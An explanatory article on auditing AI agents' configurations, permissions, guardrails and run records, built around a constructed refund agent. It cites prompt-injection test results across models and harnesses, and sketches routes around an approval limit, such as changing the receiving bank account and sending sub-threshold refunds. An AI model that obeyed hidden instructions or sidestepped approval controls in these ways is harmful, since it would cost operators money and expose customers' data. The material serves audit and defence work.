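# Auditing the configuration, permissions and guardrails of AI agents

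## What an AI agent consists of and what an audit is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, with limited supervision between steps. A chatbot can draft a reply to a customer's complaint, but a person decides what to do with the draft. An agent may look up the order, refund the customer and send the reply itself. People set which tools the agent has, which accounts it can reach and which actions need someone's approval, and these settings determine how much it can do. An auditor checks the settings, and the records of what the agent did under them, against stated rules. The names for an agent's parts come from software engineering, and most of the audit method comes from accountancy.

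### The parts of an agent

Most agents work in repeated steps. As *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models and agent software interact, describes it, the model thinks about the task, asks for a tool, and takes the tool's output into account before its next step. The model can only produce output such as text. To "call a tool", it writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, and a separate program, the harness, executes the request. The harness also passes messages to the model and usually writes the log. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the harness manages stored state, loads extensions and enforces permissions. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses from companies that also make models, while OpenClaw is from a separate foundation.

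The only information the model has about a tool is its tool schema, a description of the tool's name, purpose and arguments. Many agents get their tools from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that offer tools through a common connection standard. Under that standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the agent's client requests a list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each one. The server can also notify the client when the list changes. An agent's tools can therefore change even if nobody edits the agent's own files.

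A tool gets its access from credentials, which are the keys, tokens and accounts it uses to reach a database or a payment service. The schema describes the tool but grants no access. A tool described as "look up an order" may well use a database account that can also delete orders.

The other parts are instructions (the text given to the model with every task), memory that carries over between runs, hosting (the machine and network that everything runs on), and guardrails. A guardrail is a control that blocks, alters or escalates an agent's input, output or action, using a fixed rule, a trained classifier or human approval. The agent configuration consists of the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, guardrails, memory and hosting.

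Take a constructed example, an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It reads orders, issues refunds up to $100 and emails customers.

| Part | In the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | One fixed version of a commercial language model |
| Harness | A program that the shop's engineers run; it executes tool calls and logs each run |
| Instructions | Settle complaints politely; refund only orders the customer placed; never refund more than $100 |
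| Tools and arguments | `read_order` (order number); `issue_refund` (order number, amount); `send_email` (recipient, subject, text) |
| MCP servers | The shop's own server for orders and refunds; the mail provider's server for email |
| Credentials | An account on the order database, a key for the payment provider, a token for the mail provider |
| Memory | Notes on earlier conversations with the same customer |
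| Guardrails | A rule in the harness that holds any refund above $100 until a member of staff approves it |
| Hosting | A container in the shop's cloud account |

The $100 figure appears in both the instructions and the harness. The model may or may not follow the instructions, but the harness code runs either way. The table doesn't show whether the payment provider would refuse a larger refund. The payment provider and the mail provider also keep their own logs, separate from the harness's log.

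### One model, several agents

The tests that companies and institutes run on language models before release are not enough to assess an agent, because what an agent can do also depends on its tools. Removing `issue_refund` stops any model in the shop's harness from paying anyone, and connecting a tool for deleting accounts lets the same model delete them. A test of the model alone would not reveal either change. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety, therefore tests the combination of model, harness and environment, in which the model's output is only one step. Anthropic likewise says in its engineering guidance that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

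Bai and colleagues tested how much difference the harness makes when the tasks stay the same. They built 128 sandboxed cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent has to handle, such as an email or a configuration file. They ran each case three times with every combination of four models and three harnesses, and counted how often the attacks succeeded.

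| Attack success | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 completed the ordinary request in more than 92% of runs in every harness, so a test of usefulness would hardly have distinguished the three agents. The ranking of the models also changes with the harness. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro appear equally vulnerable, but in Hermes the attack succeeds almost three times as often against DeepSeek. An auditor therefore can't use a fixed correction to convert a model's score from one harness to another. The attacks were staged and another language model graded the outcomes, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the size of the gaps.

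It's less clear which models depend most on their harness. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, reports that stronger models do, in that the same task may lead to harm in one harness but not in another. *Finding the Right Fit* cites an earlier benchmark, Harness-Bench, which found that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness. These results need not conflict, because the first concerns harm and the second comes from a broader assessment that includes task completion and efficiency.

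Settings within a single harness can affect an agent's abilities just as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol played a set of simple puzzle games so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that outcome, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later measured a gap in the same direction. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a newer model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in one with comparable memory features, at the same reasoning effort.

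The best evidence on the other side comes from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026). They ran twelve models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks and concluded that the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. Average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. Several of the authors maintain OpenClaw, which came first among the harnesses by a hundredth of a percentage point. The averages also hide large differences between harnesses for individual models. For example, a model called Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of attempts in the harness Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The averages are a reasonable starting point for choosing an assistant, but an auditor has to examine one particular pairing of model and harness. Koc and colleagues also ran every harness with its default tools, so their results don't show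 what happens when an operator changes the permissions.

### What an assurance engagement is

Accountants have a general standard for checking statements about matters other than past financial results. It is the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote for work as varied as there are statements to check. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers evidence in order to express a conclusion that gives other people more confidence in a statement. Those people are the intended users. The party answerable for the thing under examination is the responsible party, and it can't be the only user. For the refund agent the shop is the responsible party, and a bank or a large customer might be the user. The main terms then fall into place:

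- **Underlying subject matter** is the phenomenon itself, such as the agent's refunds in March.
- **Criteria** are the benchmarks for judging it, such as version 3 of a refund policy under which a member of staff must approve anything above $100.
- **Subject matter information** is the result of applying the criteria, such as the shop's statement that every refund in March complied with the policy.
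- **Evidence** is the information on which the practitioner bases a conclusion. It has to be sufficient, which concerns its quantity, and appropriate, which concerns its quality.
- **The conclusion** goes into a written report.

In an attestation engagement, the shop measures the refunds against the policy and the practitioner checks the result, while in a direct engagement the practitioner does the measuring. The standard also distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. Limited assurance involves less work and a higher risk, and the practitioner states only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error. A reader who mistakes limited assurance for reasonable assurance will trust the agent more than the work justifies.

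Many of the requirements apply before any testing begins. The practitioner may accept the engagement only if the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users, and if the practitioner expects to obtain the necessary evidence. The claim "Our agent is safe" contains no criteria that a practitioner could apply. If the client restricts the work so much that the practitioner expects to reach no conclusion, the practitioner must decline it as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires it.

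Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies this structure to agents. A policy and its version serve as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the run records are the evidence. Zhao borrows only the structure, leaving out sampling, materiality (how large an error must be to matter) and the auditor's independence. Writers on AI generally use "audit" loosely. It can mean a program that scans a configuration file in a second, with no practitioner responsible for a conclusion.

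### Design and operating effectiveness

A control can fail because it is unfit for its purpose, even when everyone applies it as written, or because people don't carry out a well-designed control. Auditors call the first a question of design and the second a question of operating effectiveness. ISAE 3000 applies this distinction to the controls behind a statement. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must evaluate the design of those controls and establish that they exist in practice, and asking the staff isn't enough. A practitioner who means to rely on the controls must also obtain evidence that they operated effectively.

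A familiar example is the SOC 2 report, for which an accountant examines a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to the Journal of Accountancy, management makes a formal assertion about its system and controls, and a certified public accountant gives an opinion on the same points. Blanco-Best (2022), in a written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans, lists the Trust Services Criteria, which are public, as the basis for judging both design and operating effectiveness.

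SOC 2 reports come in two types. *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, a guide from the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, explains that a Type 1 report covers the design of controls as of one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a review period. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* puts that period at 6 to 18 months.

The refund agent's approval rule illustrates the difference between the two questions. To assess its design, an auditor would ask whether the rule catches a refund of $150 and whether it also catches two refunds of $75 on the same order. To assess its operation, the auditor would ask whether the rule ran on every refund from January to June, including those made on the afternoon the engineers replaced the harness. Finding no fault in the design on 1 March would not establish that the rule ran on the afternoon of the replacement.

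### What evidence exists, and when

Whether an auditor can answer such questions depends partly on the agent. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it didn't. A system has auditability if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened from the evidence.

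Nian and colleagues' central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is true by definition because they define auditability as the property that makes accountability possible. More usefully, they conclude that if a log omits a field on which a policy depends, nobody can determine from that log whether the agent complied, however many other events it contains. For example, if a log records every call to `issue_refund` but not the amounts, an auditor cannot use it to check whether the agent kept to a $100 refund limit. They also divide auditability into five dimensions, one of which is the integrity of the evidence.

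The evidence also changes with time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, distinguish three states.

Before a run, an auditor has only the declared configuration and can check whether the refund agent's tool list gives it wider permissions than the task needs. During a run, the record is still growing and the outcome is unknown, so the auditor asks whether something is going wrong. A monitor that raises too many false alarms is of little use here. After the run, the auditor has the whole record and can ask whether the agent failed, at which step, and from what kind of fault.

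Each state has a limit that the others can't fully make up for. A configuration can show what an agent could do, as Zhao puts it, but only a run record shows what it did. An auditor can therefore use the configuration to assess much of a control's design, but not to settle whether the control operated effectively. Nian and colleagues point out that a control can both stop an action and create a protected record of it only during the run. Afterwards, an auditor has to work with whatever evidence survived and can't add a field that the log never captured.

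Even a complete transcript may not contain the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the place to check is the payment provider's ledger. Zhao, Li and colleagues warn that a thin record and a weak method can produce the same poor audit score, so the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

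*CatchBench*, *Auditable Agents* and *Auditable Claims* share an author, Yue Zhao of the University of Southern California. Their terms are useful, but one research group proposed them, and no standards body has adopted them as a set.

### Where the subject came from

The early frameworks covered algorithms and language models rather than agents, and are now of historical interest. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) set out an end-to-end process for organisations to audit their own algorithms internally, including who is responsible for what. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) divided the audit into three layers: the developer's governance, the model itself, and the applications people build on it. An audit of an agent's configuration is closest to the third. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues,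 2024) addressed agents directly. It classified the measures that would let outsiders see what agents do and outlined possible mechanisms, but did not build an audit system.

Nian and colleagues argue that the first two frameworks address development processes, governance and the properties of models, but not what happens once a model takes actions, delegates tasks and deals with outside services. Newer work on records has the same gap. Nian and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Ojewale and colleagues for tamper-evident audit trails that follow a language model from pretraining to monitoring. Zhao notes that the trails also link to governance records such as approvals and waivers. But the trails' event types, such as the start of fine-tuning and the completion of a deployment, omit the actions with outside effects that an agent takes during a run and the chains of steps that lead to them.

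## Setting the scope of the audit

The scope of an audit is the set of agent versions, tools, environments, actions and dates it covers, together with its exclusions. The findings hold only within that scope. An auditor sets the scope by starting from a claim that someone wants to rely on, because different claims about the same software require different audits. A bank that processes the shop's payments may want to know whether staff approve every large refund the refund agent makes, while a privacy regulator would ask about the order database.

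### Turning a claim into an auditable one

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period covered;
3. the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers;
4. the decision rule, meaning what the records would have to show for the claim to hold or fail.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails on all four. It doesn't specify a policy, so nobody can tell whether a refund to the wrong customer counts against it. It doesn't specify actions or dates, so it's unclear whether last year's incident matters. An auditor therefore can't pick out the relevant records, and nothing in them would oblige the operator to withdraw the claim.

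Zhao repairs a better claim, a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email". The rewritten version says that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a named policy. That policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the email goes out. The new claim is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments, lets one approval cover a batch of documents, and applies to only one version of the policy. If the firm used this audit to keep advertising the original claim, it would mislead its customers even if every email had passed. Zhao's worksheet keeps the original wording as its first entry so that readers can compare the two.

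The definition works best for claims that can be checked against records. A rule such as "discloses no identifying information" depends on what the text means, and Zhao lists it as out of reach. An auditor who applies the definition mechanically may audit only what the logs contain and miss what concerns the bank or the regulator. The email case is constructed, and Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent.

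### Listing what the audit covers

Once the claim is clear, the auditor and the operator go through its parts. They start with the policy, where a close reading often turns up a gap. For instance, version 3 of the shop's refund policy has no rule for how to treat two refunds of $75 on the same order. They have to settle this before anyone opens a log, because afterward the shop will know which reading makes its record look clean.

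The inventory of the agent takes longest. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs a private certification standard for agents called AIUC-1, submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC wrote that a full boundary may include model versions, prompts, guardrails, memory, tools, credentials, sub-agents, approval points, transaction limits and the live environment. It also described an operating envelope, the tasks, users, data, counterparties and limits within which someone has approved the agent to operate. The envelope matters because two shops can run identical software in different ways. An agent that only logged-in customers can reach through a web chat faces fewer attackers than one that reads every email sent to a public address. The scope therefore has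 to list channels and users as well as components, and trace where data goes, for example from the order database to the model's provider.

Operators forget things, so the auditor needs a second source to check their list against. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes an audit protocol that starts with a signed inventory of agents, tools, credentials, memory and the systems the agents act on. A third party can compare the inventory with the system that issues accounts, the key store and the configuration of the traffic gateway. A key that appears in the store but not in the inventory usually means the inventory is incomplete. The model's documentation is less useful here. Zhao notes that draft documentation templates from NIST, the US standards agency, cover datasets and models but leave whole systems to future work, so they have no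 defined field for an approval gate.

The period affects what an audit can show. If no refund in March exceeded $100, an audit of March can't show whether the approval rule works in practice. The parties also have to choose which date counts for a refund that a customer requested on 31 March and the shop paid on 1 April.

The scope statement then lists what the audit left out, with a reason for each exclusion. "We left out the telephone channel because it opened in April" lets a reader judge whether the omission matters. Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule for individual records, "unknown scope is not coverage", applies equally well to whole audits: a reader who finds no mention of the telephone channel should assume that nobody tested it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that even a technically rigorous evaluation of an AI system can offer little insight if it is reported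 selectively, and they propose a card that sets out six types of context alongside the result.

The decision rule comes last, and Zhao advises auditors to agree on it with the operator before examining any records. For the refund agent, the rule might count all refunds on one order within 24 hours as a single refund. One unapproved refund above $100 would then be enough to contradict the claim.

### Parts that don't fit neatly inside or outside

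Some parts of an agent belong to someone else or change too quickly to list. The auditor can include such a part in the audit, exclude it, or rely on another party's report on it. The right choice depends on who controls the part and what it can do.

A Model Context Protocol server can change its tools while an agent is in use, so a list of the agent's tools may be out of date a day later. The auditor can't examine tools that don't exist yet, or rely on anyone else's report about them. Excluding them from the audit is honest only if the harness refuses to call any tool that isn't on an approved list. Otherwise the real agent may be able to use tools that the audit assumes it can't. A practical scope excludes unlisted tools but includes the harness's refusal to call them, which the auditor can test by offering the agent a new tool and watching what the harness does.

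Including a third-party MCP server, such as the mail provider's, would mean examining another company's code and logs, which the company may well not allow. If the auditor excludes the server, the audit still covers what the agent sent to it and what came back, but not what happened in between. The usual compromise is to rely on the provider's existing certifications and audit reports. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, from an industry body for cloud security, tell auditors to look for ISO 27001 certification, which concerns information security, and for SOC 2 reports. An auditor who relies on such a report has to check that it covers the MCP server as well as the older mail service, and that its period overlaps with the audit's. AIUC warns that a provider's certificate doesn't demonstrate that a customer has configured a particular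 use correctly. For example, a report that found no problems at the mail provider wouldn't show that the shop gave its agent a token that also reads the whole company's inbox.

Sub-agents are agents to which the main agent hands part of a task. Suppose the refund agent passes suspicious complaints to a second agent that looks for fraud. If the fraud agent can use the refund agent's credentials, excluding it from the audit omits part of what the refund agent can do. The auditor can reasonably exclude the fraud agent if it has no credentials and only returns a recommendation, but should then treat that recommendation as untrusted input. If another company runs the fraud agent, it makes sense to rely on that company's report, provided the report covers the same version and the same kind of task. To choose among these options, the auditor needs to know which agent delegated what to which, so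 Ghanem and Al-Bander include the delegation chain in their inventory. Singla's *Agent Identity Protocol* proposes credentials that trace an agent's authority back to a named person, which may lead to better records, but it is an individual's draft and not an adopted standard.

Agents that staff build without approval cause a different problem, because the operator doesn't know they exist. An employee might connect a commercial assistant to the order database with her own login and let it settle complaints. No other party will have reported on it. Whether the auditor can exclude it depends on the wording of the claim. The auditor can fairly exclude it if the claim is "Refund agent 2.3 issued no unapproved refund", which covers only that agent. If the claim is "No AI agent at the shop issued an unapproved refund", the auditor has to search for unknown agents by comparing accounts and keys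 with the inventory and checking the payment ledger for refunds that no known agent or person made.

A vendor's customers may control settings that change what the agent can do. The auditor can include these settings by testing particular values, which covers customers who keep those values. If the auditor excludes them, the customer has to test them, and the report must say so, because a customer may otherwise assume that someone has tested the agent as she set it up. The customer relies on the vendor's report for the parts the vendor controls, and the vendor relies on the customer to check the rest. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) treat the customer as responsible for designing and enforcing controls within its own organisation. According to AIUC, a document dividing responsibility between platform and deployer is optional under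 AIUC-1, so a certified vendor may not have written one.

### Matching depth to risk

Auditors can't test everything equally thoroughly. In a light audit, they might read the configuration and try a few cases. In a deep one, they attack the agent repeatedly and compare every action it took during the audited period with an outside record. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI about a new auditing institute called Averi, describes a similar scale for AI systems in general, from limited to very high assurance. Each level involves more access and a fuller assessment than the one below it.

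*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, an audit firm accredited for that standard, says that a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. AIUC suggests more specific indicators, including the maximum value and speed of transactions, the volume and sensitivity of the records the agent can access, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake.

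These indicators work best in combination. If the refund agent can pay $100 without approval, makes at most 60 refunds an hour, and nobody would notice an error during an eight-hour shift, the shop could lose up to

$$\$100 \times 60 \times 8 = \$48{,}000.$$

A limit of $100 per refund doesn't show the total possible loss, which is the limit multiplied by the rate of refunds and the time to detection. Halving the time to detection reduces the possible loss as much as halving the limit, so an auditor should examine the monitoring as carefully as the limit.

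Risk also varies from one tool to another within the same agent:

| Tool | Can the shop undo a mistake? | Money at stake | Data reached | Suitable depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | No, once a stranger has seen the order | None directly | Every order that the database account can read | Check the account's rights and sample the runs |
| `issue_refund` | Sometimes, if the customer cooperates | Up to $48,000 a shift | One order and its payment reference | Try to get round the limit; check every refund against the ledger |
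| `send_email` | No | None directly, but a message can promise a refund | Whatever the model has read during the task | Attack with hidden instructions and inspect recipients and contents |

`send_email` would rank last if the auditor considered only financial loss. It ranks higher once the auditor considers that nobody can recall a customer's address after the agent has emailed it to a stranger.

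AIUC proposes that the institution running an agent judge how serious the risk is, and argues against universal numerical thresholds. If that judgment decides the depth of the audit, an operator that underrates its agent's risk will get a lighter audit. An auditor can guard against this by working out the exposure from the agent's credentials and transaction limits rather than accepting the operator's label of "low risk".

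### One tested configuration out of twelve

Suppose the shop starts selling its refund agent to other shops. Each buyer chooses one of two models, A or B, and one of three permission profiles. *Lookup* lets the agent read orders and send email. *Refund* adds `issue_refund`, with a payment key that allows up to $500 per refund. *Account* includes everything in *Refund* and adds a tool for changing the bank account that receives a refund. The buyer also chooses a guardrail setting. Under *Hold*, any refund above $100 waits until a staff member approves it. Under *Notify*, the agent pays at once and a staff member gets a message.

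That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 configurations, and the auditor tests one of them, Model A with Refund and Hold. The other cells in this table list the settings that differ from it:

| Profile | A, Hold | A, Notify | B, Hold | B, Notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | profile | profile, guardrail | profile, model | all three |
| Refund | **tested** | guardrail | model | model, guardrail |
| Account | profile | profile, guardrail | profile, model | all three |

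The scope statement could read as follows:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "Staff approve every large refund." |
| Auditable claim | A member of staff approved every refund above $100 before the agent issued it, as version 3 of the refund policy requires |
| Agent and model | Refund agent 2.3 with Model A, both at fixed versions |
| Tools and permissions | Refund profile: `read_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_email`; payment key with a ceiling of $500 |
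| Guardrail | Hold, at $100 |
| Data flows | Order details go to the model's provider; messages go to the mail provider |
| Channel and users | Web chat, for logged-in customers of the first shop |
| Environment | The first shop's live system for records; a copy with a dummy payment account for attacks |
| Period | 1–31 March 2026, by date of payment |
| Records and writers | Run records (the harness); approvals (the staff approval system); ledger (the payment provider) |
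| Depth | Every refund in the ledger, plus hostile test conversations in the copy |
| Decision rule | Refunds on one order within 24 hours count as one. A single unapproved refund above $100 contradicts the claim. The claim has support only if the ledger is complete and every such refund matches an earlier approval. Any other result leaves it undecided |
| Exclusions | The other eleven configurations, because the first shop didn't run them; the mail provider's server, because the auditor had no access; refunds that staff made by hand, because the agent didn't issue them; whether approvers understood what they approved, because no record would show it |

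Even a buyer with exactly the tested configuration can rely on only part of the report. The buyer can use the findings on the design of the approval rule and the results of the attacks, as long as the versions match. But the approvals in March came from the first shop's staff, and only the buyer's own records can help show whether its staff read a request before they click.

A buyer who has changed only the model can still use part of the design finding. Hold is a rule in the harness, so it stops a $150 refund whichever model is in use. The buyer can't use the attack results, because they depend on how the model responds to hostile text, and the tests by Bai and colleagues provide no reliable way to estimate Model B's result from Model A's.

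If Notify is set instead of Hold, the buyer can be sure without testing that the first refund above $100 will break the policy, because the agent pays before anyone approves.

Lookup has fewer permissions than the tested profile, so the claim about refunds holds automatically if the buyer has removed the payment key as well as the tool. But an agent that can't pay an angry customer may promise a refund by email instead, and an auditor who tested an agent with a working refund tool had little reason to look for such promises.

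Account is the most worrying. The agent could change the receiving bank account and then send $90 to it. Its permissions allow both steps, and Hold never applies. A test of the Refund profile couldn't have found this route, because that profile had only one of the two tools.

Testing all twelve configurations would answer these questions, but the number grows quickly as settings are added. A choice of three channels, for example, would raise it to 36. Six well-chosen configurations can cover every pair of settings at least once, though the other six would remain untested. If the budget allows only one, Schellman advises starting with the highest risk, which here would be Account with Notify. A vendor that wants a clean report has an incentive to offer Refund with Hold for testing instead.

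### Vague scopes and published examples

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser criticises the standard for not defining "AI agent". He writes that this lets the vendor decide what counts as an agent and which one to certify, and that the vendor has the same discretion over tools, data flows and deployment context. In his view, a scope described only as "the agent" usually means that the certificate won't cover what the customer actually uses. In the example above, a certificate for "the refund agent" would rest on a test of one configuration in twelve. Zeltser cites no survey of certificates, so "usually" is his own judgement, based on years of writing about such certifications. Still, vendors have a clear incentive to keep the scope vague, and doing so does them no harm unless buyers ask about it.

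AIUC has since moved some way towards his position. In its submission, it proposes definitions of "AI agent" and the wider "agentic system", and asks that assessments define the complete system in its environment. It also describes scoping under AIUC-1 as based on capabilities, architecture and deployment context. But the submission is advice to financial authorities, and it lists only what the boundary of an assessment "may include" depending on the use case, so much of the discretion remains.

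Fin, a vendor of customer service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate typically covers specific products rather than the whole organisation. IEEE, the engineering association, issues its CertifAIEd certificate for the product that the assessor examined. A product is a broader unit than a configuration, since all twelve refund agents would have the same product name. According to Fin, a certified company gets a badge for its website and a separate audit report, and buyers should ask for the report. The details of the scope are in the report, so a buyer who sees only the badge can't compare the scope with her own settings.

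Published examples of scope statements come mostly from neighbouring fields. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* offers a sample for an invented company seeking certification of its AI management system, the policies and processes through which it governs AI. The sample gives the company's role, software platform and headquarters, and cites a dated version of the document listing which controls apply. It includes no model version, tool or permission. This is reasonable for an audit of management processes, but a customer would be wrong to treat it as evidence about one of the company's agents.

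UK Government Security's *GovAssure Scoping Document* (2024) is a better pattern, although it covers the cyber security of government departments, not agents. Its worked example, for an invented department, starts with the organisation, then identifies the essential services, the critical systems that support them, and finally the systems in scope. The document also asks departments to record how they reached each decision. A buyer of the refund agent could ask the vendor for a similar record that lists the products on sale, the configurations on offer and the one the auditor tested, and gives the reason for leaving out each of the others.

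## Establishing which configuration was in force

The scope statement for the refund agent lists version 2.3, Model A, three tools and an approval rule at $100, all as reported by the shop. Before applying any finding to the live agent, an auditor has to check that the deployed agent is the documented one. Under Zhao's rule for this check, the run records must contain identifiers for the model, the tool schemas and every versioned system control, such as the approval rule, and these identifiers must match the versions in force.

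Most of the work is establishing which settings applied during the period under audit. An auditor who opens the configuration file in April sees April's settings, even if the audit covers March. The auditor therefore needs the deployment history as well as the documentation, and has to compare both with the run records. The configuration file alone can answer some questions. In Zhao's constructed example, the tool list is enough to establish that an agent is allowed to send email to any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer.

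### Checking the inventory against other systems

The auditor starts from the signed inventory that the operator supplied during scoping. The signature shows who supplied the list and that nobody has altered it since, but the list may still be incomplete. Each of the three systems that Ghanem and Al-Bander name as a cross-check provides different evidence:

- An export from the identity provider, which issues accounts, should include every account that the refund agent uses.
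- The secret store often records which program read each key or token and when.
- The gateway's configuration and logs give the destinations of the agent's traffic.

The auditor checks the inventory against the gateway log and the log against the inventory. If the log for March contains calls to a translation service that the inventory omits, either the agent has an undocumented tool or another program shares its route to the internet. If the inventory lists a server for address checks but the gateway carried no traffic to it all month, the shop may have removed that tool and forgotten to update the inventory, which would make the rest of the inventory less trustworthy.

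These systems can't show everything. If an engineer pasted a payment key straight into a configuration file, the secret store never held it, so the auditor should also search the agent's files for text that looks like a key. The auditor has to test separately what each account and key can reach.

### Bills of materials

Software companies already exchange software bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a program's components, their versions and their dependencies. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes two widely adopted standard formats with similar core features, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP. With these formats, an auditor can use a program to compare March's bill with April's and list the differences.

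Packages are only some of an agent's parts. Version 3.0 of SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets, but Pepe and D'Amici (2026) report in *AIGen* that tools for automatically generating compliant bills of materials are still scarce. Their own tool accepts plug-ins, so an operator could write a collector for parts it doesn't cover.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds custom fields to CycloneDX 1.5. One holds a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file's contents change. Another holds run settings such as quantisation, the reduced numerical precision at which some operators run a model. But a shop that rents Model A through a provider's interface has no file to hash, so it can record only the name the provider gives.

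Tools are harder to describe. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that a third-party MCP server is more than an installed package, because its tool names, descriptions and argument schemas directly affect what the agent plans and which tools it calls. The paper proposes a "Semantic MCP-BOM" to record those details. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a wider Agent Bill of Materials that adds system prompts and the memory an agent starts with. It also marks which fields already have an equivalent in CycloneDX.

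| Part of the refund agent | Place in a bill of materials |
|---|---|
| Harness and software libraries | Ordinary component entries in either format |
| Model | AI profile in SPDX 3.0; custom hash field in the CycloneDX extension |
| Name of each tool or MCP server | Existing equivalent in CycloneDX |
| Tool descriptions and approval points | Proposed Semantic MCP-BOM |
| Instructions and starting memory | Proposed Agent Bill of Materials |
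| Changes while the agent runs | Outside a conventional bill, which is static |

In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev (2026) tries to fill the last row with programs that monitor the running environment and add what they find to the bill. These extensions are research proposals, and two operators who adopt different ones will produce bills that are hard to compare. The CycloneDX extension passes the format's standard validators, but a validator that ignores custom fields would also accept a bill that omits them. An auditor therefore can't assume that a valid bill is complete, and has to check it against other systems like any other inventory.

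### Fixing versions with hashes

An engineer can edit a file without changing its version number, so the auditor hashes the instructions, the guardrail rules and the full set of tool schemas. A hash is computed from the contents, so it changes when they do. It helps to put the schemas' fields in a fixed order before hashing, because otherwise a harmless reordering also changes the hash.

Checks simpler than comparing hashes can fail badly. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements from a verification infrastructure provider that repeatedly observed public web addresses. The hash changed between observations for 298 pages, but 294 of those pages kept the same length, so comparing file sizes would have missed nearly every change. The provider also had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the content, usually because the reading program had stopped at its size limit.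 A hash covers only the content that was read, so if an MCP server returns its tools in several batches and the auditor hashes only the first, a new tool in the second batch goes unnoticed.

Tool descriptions need the same care as code. Suppose the shop's staff reword one description on 14 March:

| | Before 14 March | From 14 March |
|---|---|---|
| Description of `issue_refund` | "Refund an order. Call only after `read_order` confirms who bought it." | "Refund an order. Call when a customer reports a problem." |
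| Arguments | Order number, amount | Order number, amount |
| Program code | Version 2.3 | Version 2.3 |
| Hash of the schema | First value | Different value |

A customer then complains about a missing parcel and gives a stranger's order number. With the old description, the model has a clear reason to look up the order first, and the lookup returns another buyer's name. With the new one, it may issue an $80 refund straight away. The agent's instructions still forbid refunds on other people's orders, but the new description conflicts with them. The approval rule doesn't apply because the refund is below $100. A review of code changes would miss the new description because no code changed.

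### Matching the versions to the runs

With these versions fixed, the auditor looks for the same identifiers in the run records. For the refund agent, the comparison might look like this:

| Part | Fixed in advance | Needed in each run record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's identifier for one dated version | The identifier that came back with the model's response |
| Instructions | Hash of the full text | Hash of the text that the harness sent |
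| Tool schemas | Hash of the complete list | Hash of the list that the model received |
| Approval rule | Hash of the rule file | Hash of the rules that the harness loaded |
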